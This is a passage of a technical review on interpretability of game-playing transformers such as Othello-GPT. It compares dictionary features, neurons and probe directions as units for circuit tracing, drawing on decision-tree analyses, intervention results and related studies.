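| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.52 and 0.95 suggests that the dictionary contains nearly the whole board but spreads each square over several features. Suppose A2 is mine on 100 boards, and five features each detect a different arrangement of discs that includes the one on A2. If each feature is active on its own 20 of these boards and on no others, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Together the five features identify all 100 boards, so their combined F1 is 1.

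The independent researcher had found a feature of this kind, which was most active when five squares in a row were all white. A sparsity penalty encourages such features, as it did in Olah's toy model. (The best coverage and the best reconstruction may come from different autoencoders. Neither score covers empty squares, so the nine features from the earlier count wouldn't have raised them.)

The chess scores had the same gap, with coverage of 0.48 and reconstruction of 0.85. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer (2025)* also argues that sparse autoencoders capture compositional features in Othello, whereas probes mainly find what is useful for classification.

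A dictionary that rebuilds the activations well has to contain the information about the board somewhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test that removed each square's probe directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so there seems to be no second linear copy of the board at that point. The 33% is surprisingly low, though, because a probe that always guessed a square's most common state should do better unless the three states were equally common in the test.

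How well the features recover the board also depends on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the same layer of Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features and an average of 184 to 260 active. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 despite the similar sparsity. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Cao and colleagues chose the version of each type closest to the target sparsity, not the one with the best score. Still, a researcher who used only the worst of these dictionaries could easily conclude that the network doesn't keep track of the board.

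Measures of how well a dictionary rebuilds activations don't necessarily reveal differences in how well its features capture the board. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and performance loss, but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

Having a square spread over several features is mainly an inconvenience for tracing. A circuit for "A1 is legal" would have to include features for many arrangements that contain A2, and the circuit would differ between games even if the network used the same direction each time.

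### Explaining the features of a whole model

Zhang tried to explain all the features of the six-layer 6×6 Othello model mentioned earlier, instead of looking for particular ones. Zhang trained the model, which has a residual stream of width 128, on about 5.7 million random games. If a position has k legal moves, on average 99.62% of the model's top k predictions are legal.

Each layer has two dictionaries of 8,192 features, a transcoder for the MLP and an autoencoder for the residual stream after the layer. A feature is active only above its learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from board to board. With any one of the twelve dictionaries in place, the model's accuracy stayed above 99.2%.

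Zhang then described each board by about 700 yes-or-no properties, including the disc on each square, the squares just flipped, the last six moves, the directions of the flips, the stage of the game and the number of legal moves. For each feature, Zhang trained decision trees, each a series of up to ten yes-or-no questions about these properties, to predict when the feature is active. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached that.

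Many features in the first layer have simple rules. One is active only while a particular two of the four opening squares are both empty. A feature in the next layer responds to endgames, when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves. Rules this accurate are much rarer in later layers. The table gives the share of features whose decision tree passes each threshold.

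| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Across all layers, 410 of 5,725 transcoder features (about 7%) pass the stricter threshold, compared with 940 of 6,913 autoencoder features (about 14%).

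The steady decline depends on that threshold. At 0.90, the share of transcoder features that meet it falls until layer 3 and then rises again, and it is higher at layer 5 than at layer 2. Zhang warns that most of the rules for late-layer features come from deep, complicated trees that people can't really understand. So a tree can often predict roughly when a late feature is active without giving a usable explanation.

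The scores may also be too high for rare features. Zhang collected equal numbers of active and inactive examples, and it seems likely that the examples used for scoring were balanced too. Suppose a tree correctly classifies 99% of active examples and 99% of inactive ones. Its F1 on a balanced sample is 0.99. If the feature is active on only 1% of real positions, half of the tree's positive predictions there are wrong, and its F1 falls to 0.66.

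The percentages also leave out features with too few examples to fit a tree. In the first transcoder, Zhang analysed only 258 of the 543 features that were ever active.

Many features are unnecessary for good predictions. Zhang removed the least active features from each transcoder and recorded how many the model needed to keep an accuracy of about 99.5%.

| Layer | Features needed | Of these, F1 > 0.99 | Of these, F1 > 0.90 |
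|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 150 | 219 |
| 1 | 205 | 38 | 185 |
| 2 | 743 | 67 | 437 |
| 3 | 301 | 23 | 258 |
| 4 | 265 | 10 | 201 |
| 5 | 800 | 2 | 494 |

These sets aren't necessarily the smallest possible, because a rarely active feature may matter more than a common one. But in layer 3, 86% of the features in these sets pass 0.90, compared with fewer than half of all features. Layer 5 remains a problem, since only two of its 800 features have a nearly perfect rule.

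### Six interventions on one game

A good rule shows when a feature is active but not whether the model uses it. Zhang therefore changed features at chosen points of a single 32-move game and watched the predicted moves. (Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35.)

| Dictionary | Intervention | Quantity measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, layer 0 | Swap the features for "move is 32" and "move is 18" | Probability of the move legal only after 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
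| Transcoder, layer 4 | Zero nine features related to the opponent's disc on 8 | Probability of the move legal only without that disc | 0.02% | 7.37% |
| Transcoder, layer 0 | Zero "19 not yet played" at step 3 | Probability of 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Transcoder, layer 1 | Zero a feature with a compound rule | Total probability of legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% |
| Autoencoder, layer 2 | Zero "16 not yet played" | Probability of 16 | Varies over 14 steps | More than 90% lower at each step |
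| Autoencoder, layer 4 | Zero ten features related to the opponent's disc on 20 | Probability of moves legal only without that disc | 20.0% | 34.1% |

The swap is the most convincing result because it changed the predictions in the specific way that the two labels imply. The probability of the moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. "Not yet played" features also behave as expected, since a model should stop predicting a move to a square that it no longer represents as available.

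The board-state results are weaker. Zeroing the nine features for the disc on 8 made a newly legal move more likely. The moves that depended on the disc should have become illegal, but their probability fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. Zeroing three of the nine lowered it further, to 17.5%. The features' effects therefore don't simply add up, and zeroing all nine doesn't remove the disc from the model's internal board. Nanda and colleagues came much closer to doing this with probe directions in the original Othello-GPT, although they edited every layer.

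Zeroing the corresponding features in layer 2 or 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that later layers recompute the missing information, or that other features in the same layer also carry it. In either case, a large traced contribution from these features wouldn't mean the model needs them. Zeroing the features in all three layers at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

Before the last intervention, the moves it was meant to make legal already had a probability of 20%, which is puzzling because they should have been illegal on the real board. Inserting the autoencoder may have disturbed the predictions, or the model may get this position wrong. The result was much clearer when Zhang repeated the intervention for the disc on square 14, where the same kind of probability rose from 1.06% to 21.76%.

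The model also made a mistake in the fourth case, giving an illegal move a probability of 19.6%. Zeroing the compound feature lowered this to 6.2%. He et al. had hoped to trace wrong predictions to the features that cause them, and this feature would be a good one to examine first.

Control interventions on unrelated features changed the probabilities by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The six cases show that the model uses some of the features that have good rules. They can't show how many, because they come from one game and Zhang chose features whose effects were easy to predict.

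### Opaque layers or missing properties

The poor results in late layers may mean that the features don't correspond to anything simple, or that the list of 700 properties lacks the right descriptions. Zhang tested this by replacing each tree with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. If the properties were adequate and single trees were too simple, the forest should do much better.

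It rarely did. For about 70% of features, both methods reached an F1 above 0.90. Only the forest did so for 13.3% of transcoder features and 7.7% of autoencoder features, and neither did for 13.1% and 20.0%. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is the list of properties. (The figure of 70% is hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where only about half of the autoencoder features pass 0.90. Zhang must have scored the trees differently in the two analyses.)

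This explains some of the failures, but not why so few late features pass 0.99. The last layer should contain a feature for "A1 is legal", and the rule for that feature is simple to state. But on some boards, a tree that tests one square at a time would need at least 12 tests to rule A1 out, four along each of its three lines. Zhang's trees and the trees in the forest were limited to ten. Such boards are rare, so a shorter tree could still score above 0.90, which is the pattern in layer 5.

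Zhang's list includes the number and "spatial distribution" of legal moves, which may or may not include the legality of each square. A simple test would be to add the 316 line patterns and the legality of the 32 playable squares to the list, then train the trees again. A sharp rise in the layer 5 scores would show that the old list was inadequate, while little change would make it much more likely that the features have no simple description.

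The dictionaries are a third possible cause. On average, between 10 and 30 transcoder features are active at each move in layers 0 to 4, but 228 are active in layer 5, where the stream has only 128 dimensions. The autoencoder in layer 5 has 256 active features. With more active features than dimensions, there is little reason to expect each feature to have a separate meaning. Zhang found that changing the weight of the sparsity penalty made almost no difference, so a sparser dictionary for this layer would probably require a different training method.

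The model's accuracy hardly changes when the dictionaries replace the original activations, but this doesn't establish Zhang's claim that the dictionaries can't be to blame. Zhang trained them to preserve the predicted moves while keeping few features active, not to rebuild the activations, so a transcoder could meet that goal through a different computation from the original MLP's. Accuracy also doesn't measure how the model divides probability among the legal moves. Cao and colleagues' eight autoencoders show how much the recovered features can differ even for the same layer of the same model.

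The board is still easy to read from the late layers, even though few individual features there have a simple rule. A linear probe recovers it with 98.0% accuracy after layer 4 and 96.8% after layer 5.

Zhang considers it currently impossible to trace this model completely because so few features in layer 5 are interpretable. Researchers could still calculate contributions between the model's transcoder features, but they couldn't interpret most of the resulting graph. A partial circuit seems more realistic. Layer 4 contains a feature for an opponent's disc on square 8, with an F1 of 0.96, and about three quarters of the transcoder features the model needs in that layer have an F1 above 0.90. Tracing the square 8 feature back to the moves would avoid layer 5, but it would require a way to trace through the attention layers, for which Zhang trained no dictionaries.

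## Features compared with neurons and probe directions

Most of the late-layer features in Zhang's model have no simple description, so neurons or probe directions might be better units for a circuit. To test this, researchers would have to compare all three under the same conditions.

A fair comparison of features with neurons or probe directions should use the same model and the same behaviour, since a 6×6 Othello model can differ from an 8×8 one for reasons unrelated to the choice of unit. The numbers of units should also match. Any given label is more likely to have a good match among 8,192 features than among 2,048 neurons, and a circuit of 500 units will usually reproduce a prediction better than one of 50. Both circuits should come from the same tracing method, because a better rule for assigning contributions can improve the results for any kind of unit. Researchers should measure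 both how readable the units are and how much they affect the predicted moves, since a readable unit may have no effect on them, and a set of units that reproduces every move may be unreadable.

The main comparisons so far each put the units in the same model, but none of those in games meets the other conditions.

| Study | Units compared | Same number of units | Same tracing method | Readability | Effect on output |
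|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, Othello and chess | Features and probe directions | No | No tracing | Match with labelled squares | Not compared |
| *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Othello | Features, and neurons that align with probes | No | No tracing | Maps of the board | Not measured |
| Cao and colleagues, Othello | Whole dictionaries, the residual stream and probes | Similar sparsity across dictionaries | No tracing | Not measured | Not measured |
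| The BT4 study, chess | Features and neurons | Not a circuit comparison | Features only | Blind ratings by players | Features only |
| Arora and colleagues, language | Features and neurons | Yes | Yes | Neurons only, in case studies | Yes |

### A neuron with a rule that is usually right

The best-studied neuron in Othello-GPT shows what a circuit of neurons can look like. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts from an early move in one game where the model appears to change its mind about C4. After layer 0, a linear probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal chances. After layer 1, it correctly gives "theirs". (Here "theirs" is from the point of view of the player about to move, so it includes any disc that the latest move has just flipped.)

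The layer 1 MLP contributes −0.77 along the probe direction for "C4 is mine", that layer's attention heads contribute 0.19, and everything earlier contributes −0.07. One neuron, L1N421, supplies about 37% of the change. About 60% of that neuron's activation comes from the move A4, partly through a layer 0 neuron that detects this move. The rule "if A4 was the last move, C4 is theirs" therefore explains 20–25% of the change (the product of the two percentages).

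This is patch-free tracing with neurons as the upstream units and a probe direction as the target. The researcher checked the rule in 50 games. L1N421 was active when a player moved to A4 in all but six games, and in those six B4 or C4 was still empty. The neuron therefore seems to follow a more specific rule: if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The check on B4 takes two steps. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads in layer 0 send a strong negative signal from that move to the move A4. This signal keeps another neuron, L0N377, off. If B4 has not been played, L0N377 is active and inhibits L1N421. The check on C4 has not been traced.

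The rule is only approximately right, because a move to A4 may flip discs along the row or a diagonal without flipping any in the column. In 7 of the 44 games where L1N421 was active, B4 or C4 was mine. In those games, the model's internal board was wrong or ambiguous about these squares in the early layers and became correct somewhere between layers 1 and 4.

Feature L1M379 in He and colleagues' model looks cleaner than L1N421, but the difference may have more to do with how thoroughly researchers tested the two units. In the single position that He and colleagues traced, the feature's three largest contributors are exactly the three discs that explain the flip of c-3. L1N421 would also have looked exact in most single positions, and its errors became visible only over many games.

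### Neurons for legal moves

The project behind this case study also looked for neurons that detect when a move is legal. It found 610 that each correspond to a group of line patterns for one square, with an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With an F1 threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to a single square, they covered 90.6%. The published circuits of dictionary features cover only a few patterns. However, finding a neuron that detects a pattern establishes less than tracing a circuit, and nobody has traced most of these neurons back to the moves.

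Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed those of other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the move's probability by an average of 15%. The last-layer neurons write against the moves they detect, as feature 683 does in the 6×6 model, and the project's explanation is the same, that they even out the probabilities of legal moves. The evidence is stronger for the neurons because ablation confirmed the direction of their effect, while the connections of feature 683 were inferred from weights alone.

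From these findings, the researchers concluded that Othello-GPT probably works out the board by combining many local rules that are usually but not always right. They couldn't exclude a more compact algorithm that works alongside the rules.

### Decision trees fitted to neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates this manual search. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation. Each prediction could use the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in activation that the tree predicts.

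In layer 5, decision trees fit 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) with an R² above 0.7. Well-fit neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes which moves are legal, while layers 0 to 4 seem to distribute their computation of the board state over many neurons. Trees did better than a sparse linear model, as expected if the neurons compute ANDs and ORs.

The limit of four questions probably lowers these counts. A line pattern with n of the opponent's discs involves n + 2 squares, so four questions are enough only when n is 1 or 2, which leaves out 440 of the 1,036 patterns. Predicting a neuron that detects two different lines can also take more than four questions. Long lines are rarer on real boards, though, so a short tree may still predict such a neuron fairly well.

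The researchers then replaced all the neurons above the 0.7 cutoff with their trees in several layers at once, excluding layer 7, which simple rules describe poorly. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, made its predictions much worse. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves, which is a stronger result than a good fit alone.

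The researchers also ran a more specific test of whether a neuron matters only for the line it appears to detect. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines of three squares that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose trees respond to one of these lines, the target, then compared boards that had only the target line with boards that had only the other line, the control. In a second analysis, they left out the 12 playable squares next to the centre four, where the neurons seem to be less specialised.

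| Effect of ablation on the legal square | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in its score (logit) | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in its probability, percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Share of boards where its probability fell below 10% of the original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share of boards where its probability fell below 1% of the original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

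The paper's summary describes the effect on the target line as 5 to 10 times stronger than on the control. That ratio roughly holds for the share of boards with a very large fall in the move's probability on the 48 outer squares, but the average fall was only about twice as large. Some effect on the control is expected, because the ablated neurons include any that detect several lines for one square. More importantly for a circuit, even on the outer squares the move kept more than a tenth of its probability on about two thirds of the target boards, so other neurons or other parts of the model must also support it.

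### Neurons that follow exact rules are not enough

A bachelor's thesis on Othello-GPT provides some evidence against a purely rule-based account. The evidence concerns flips, which the model has to compute before it can identify legal moves.

The thesis first describes how attention carries disc colours from one move to the next. Most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, with less weight on older moves, and their attention patterns barely change from game to game. When a head reads a disc's colour from an earlier move, it keeps or swaps the label as needed, and it writes especially strongly if the disc flipped at that move. The result resembles a weighted average of the disc's past colours, dominated by its last flip.

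In one game, the model's representation of the board after layer 0 had the wrong colour for D3 at move 19. Attention in layer 1 corrected it, mostly with information from move 16, when D3 had previously flipped. The MLP then recorded that the latest move had flipped D3 again.

To test this account, the thesis ran the attention layers on only the parts of the residual stream that represent colours and flips, plus the stream's average. A probe read the same colour from this output as from the real one for 81.8% of discs. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. With only the flip information, it was still 76.8%. This supports He and colleagues' suspicion that newly flipped discs help the model override outdated colours, although the thesis calls its account a rough approximation.

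The thesis had less success with the MLP layers. The weights of one neuron, L1N1411, suggested that it detected flips along the diagonal that ends at C2. To test whether such neurons do all the flipping, the author defined exact rules, each with an end disc, a direction and a number of discs to flip, and assigned neurons to the rules they seemed to follow. At each move, the author kept the neurons for the rules that applied and fixed every other neuron at its average.

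If these neurons were enough, the model should still have flipped the right discs. It did no better than with all the neurons fixed, except in later layers, where the rules kept a great many of them.

The author regards this as mild evidence against circuits made only of neurons with exact rules. The test used one set of rules and a fairly loose criterion for assigning neurons, and the author checked only one example thoroughly. The result doesn't count against approximate rules. L1N421, for example, responds to occupied squares whatever their colour, so it might not qualify for any exact rule even though it helps to update the board.

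The weights of a layer 5 neuron that detects legal moves suggest that it may write directly to a move's score, but the model can apparently do almost as well without that direct route. In another experiment in the thesis, the author removed the outputs of layers 1 to 6 from the residual stream just before the last MLP, so that they could affect the prediction only through the attention heads of layer 7. The model's first choice was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally.

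### The supposed ceiling for neurons

Zhang's thesis argues that superposition limited decision trees for neurons to an R² of about 0.8, and that dictionary features remove this limit, since the trees for features reached an F1 above 0.99. However, the neuron and feature results come from two studies that differ in almost every respect relevant to the comparison, including the metric.

| | Trees for neurons | Zhang's trees for features |
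|---|---|---|
| Board | 8×8 | 6×6 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 128 |
| What the tree predicts | How active the unit is | Whether the unit is active |
| Score | R² | F1 |
| Maximum number of questions | 4 | 10 |
| Properties available | 320 | About 700 |

The gap could come entirely from the use of different scores, F1 and R². For example, a neuron might be active on 10% of boards, with a strength of 0.5 on half of those and 1.5 on the other half. A tree that perfectly predicts when the neuron is active and always guesses a strength of 1 has an F1 of 1 but an R² of only 0.78. A neuron with a perfect on-off rule can therefore appear to be limited to an R² of about 0.8.

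Neurons can also reach high F1 scores. All 610 neurons for legal moves exceeded 0.99, Zhang's strictest threshold, without trees of up to ten questions. Zhang's balanced examples may also have raised the scores of rare features.

The trends over depth don't favour features either. Trees work best for neurons in layers 5 and 6 of eight, while Zhang's features become harder to describe in later layers. This contrast is only suggestive, because the models are different and the last layer is difficult in both. We don't know whether the dictionaries made Zhang's model more readable. Zhang could test this directly by fitting the same trees to the model's MLP neurons, with the same properties and number of examples, and counting how many pass 0.99. This would be easy because each MLP layer has only 512 neurons.

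### What probe directions offer

A probe has a direction for every square by design, so researchers needn't search a dictionary for features that represent D4. The directions also work well in interventions. When Nanda and colleagues used them to edit discs, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model's neurons also seem to depend on these directions. In the decision-tree study, trees given the model's internal board representation, extracted with probe directions, predicted neuron activations about as well as trees given the true board.

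A probe's weakness is that it finds only what somebody has labelled. Karvonen and colleagues' chess dictionaries contained a feature for a rook's threat to a queen and another for moves that answer a check by creating a pin, wherever on the board these occur, and no one had to train a separate probe for each. However, the researchers recognised these features by comparing them with a list of chess properties they had drawn up themselves. A dictionary can contain an unexpected feature, but someone needs the right description to notice it.

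Probes also don't show which components compute the property they read. The direction for "C4 is theirs" would be the same whether one neuron or fifty had written along it. The study of L1N421 therefore needed the probe direction to identify what had changed and the neurons to find where the change came from. For tracing, probe directions are more useful as the endpoints of a circuit than as its only parts.

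Labels give probes a large advantage when the aim is only to recover a known property, as Karvonen and colleagues' coverage scores showed. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found something similar in language models with *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They compared ways to locate a variable that a model uses in its computation. A method that learns directions with supervision did best, and autoencoder features were no better than the plain coordinates of the activations.

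### Two more comparisons of autoencoders and probes

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reaches a more favourable conclusion about autoencoders, but its comparison gives that conclusion little support. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream of an eight-layer Othello model from ten random starting points. For each starting point, they selected the 50 features that best classified the contents of a square and counted how often each square appeared. The resulting maps highlighted corners and edges in layer 1 and central squares in later layers.

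For the probes, the study counted how many neurons had weights similar to each square's probe direction. These maps were more scattered than the feature maps, which the paper interprets as a sign that autoencoders find clearer and more compositional structure. But the feature maps show which squares features classify well, while the probe maps show which squares neurons align with. A probe has a direction for every square, so there is no reason for it to favour the edges. The study also didn't test whether any of the features affect the predicted moves.

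The paper also reports a feature that predicts which discs are stable, meaning that no later move can flip them. This feature, in layer 2, had an AUROC above 0.8 for 24 squares. A second autoencoder, trained from a different starting point, also had such a feature in that layer, although other stability features varied. The feature might represent a concept that nobody had thought to probe for or, as the researchers acknowledge, a mixture of simpler facts about corners and edges. The number of stable discs also grows as the board fills up, so a feature that tracks the stage of the game could score well. Testing the feature on boards with the same number of discs would help separate these explanations.

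Cao and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison on a different question, whether an illegal last move can be detected from the model's activations. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one. A linear probe trained to recognise the difference had an AUROC of 0.94.

They also tried a method that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z travels from one move to the next:

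d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

The method compared this distance with its usual value at that point in a legal game, then compared the results for the four moves before the suspect move with those for the four starting with it. A shorter distance than usual suggests a violation. The method had an AUROC of 0.68 in the residual stream of layer 5. With distances between autoencoder feature activations, it reached about 0.75 for the best of eight autoencoder types.

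This is a fair test of whether some dictionaries make illegal moves easier to detect, since the model, layer, games and formula were the same and the dictionaries had similar sparsity. The improvement is probably slightly smaller than it looks, because Cao and colleagues chose the best dictionary using the same 500 games on which they reported its score. The gap between 0.75 and the probe's 0.94 is weak evidence about features themselves, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of illegal moves, while the other method used a single distance and ignored which features had changed.

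The result is of limited use for tracing circuits because it doesn't identify the features that register a violation or show whether the model uses them. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for future work.

### The challenge from language models

The comparison that comes closest to meeting all the conditions favours neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that need either a singular or a plural verb. After "The parents", for instance, the model should score "are" higher than "is". They ranked the units by their contribution to the difference between the two scores, kept the top k, and fixed the rest at their averages. They did this for both neurons and autoencoder features, using the same ranking method and a range of values for k.

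They evaluated each circuit in two ways. Let m(M) be the score difference in the full model, m(C) the difference when only the circuit C works normally, m(C̄) the difference when only everything outside the circuit does, and m(∅) the difference when nothing does. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model's difference is 4 and the baseline is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Completeness matters because a circuit can be sufficient even when other units in the model could do the same job.

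One of two choices that made neurons competitive was to use an MLP layer's hidden neurons, before the output matrix mixes them. Earlier studies had often treated the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden neurons could be about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which favors aligning features with single hidden neurons rather than with output coordinates.

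The other choice was the ranking method. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of intermediate activations, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds each neuron's gate fixed as ADC does. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. An earlier advantage for features may therefore have come partly from how researchers chose neurons.

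The result concerns sparsity more than readability. Arora and colleagues also traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons, but needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read. In a case study on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer. Changing one neuron alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This shows that some neurons are readable and important, but not that neurons on average are as readable as features.

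The comparison also used autoencoders rather than transcoders. Transcoders might give smaller or clearer circuits, although their features may not reflect what the layer's neurons do.

### Would the result hold for games?

Something similar probably holds in the original Othello-GPT, because its MLP layers also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rules already describe hundreds of its neurons accurately. It has 16,384 neurons (2,048 in each of eight layers) and there are 960 line patterns for the playable squares, so many patterns could have a neuron of their own. He and colleagues' smaller model has only 3,072 neurons, so more patterns may have to share neurons, and dictionary features could have a larger advantage there.

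The type of MLP could make a difference. Llama uses gated MLPs, which multiply two signals in each neuron, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this may help a model represent more features while keeping its neurons sparse. Othello-GPT's MLPs aren't gated. The chess players also rated BT4's transcoder features much higher than its neurons. But they were rating how consistent each unit's activations looked, so BT4 could still have small circuits of neurons that are individually hard to interpret.

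Attention is the larger problem for neuron circuits in game models. Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, but much of Othello-GPT's board computation is attention heads copying colours between moves. Arora and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, which lets them trace contributions from one neuron to another but gives no interpretable unit for what a head copies. Dictionary features for attention outputs provide such units, as in the circuit for L2A474. A good Othello circuit might therefore use neurons for the MLP layers and features for attention.

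Researchers could test this on the original Othello-GPT with existing methods. For a given board, they could take the difference in score between a legal square and an illegal one, rank neurons and transcoder features by the same frozen-gate rule, and measure the faithfulness and completeness of circuits of equal size. They would have to include the transcoders' errors in the comparison, since neurons have none. Othello players could then rate the units without knowing which circuit each came from, and researchers could use the 960 line patterns to test whether either circuit works beyond the boards used to find it.
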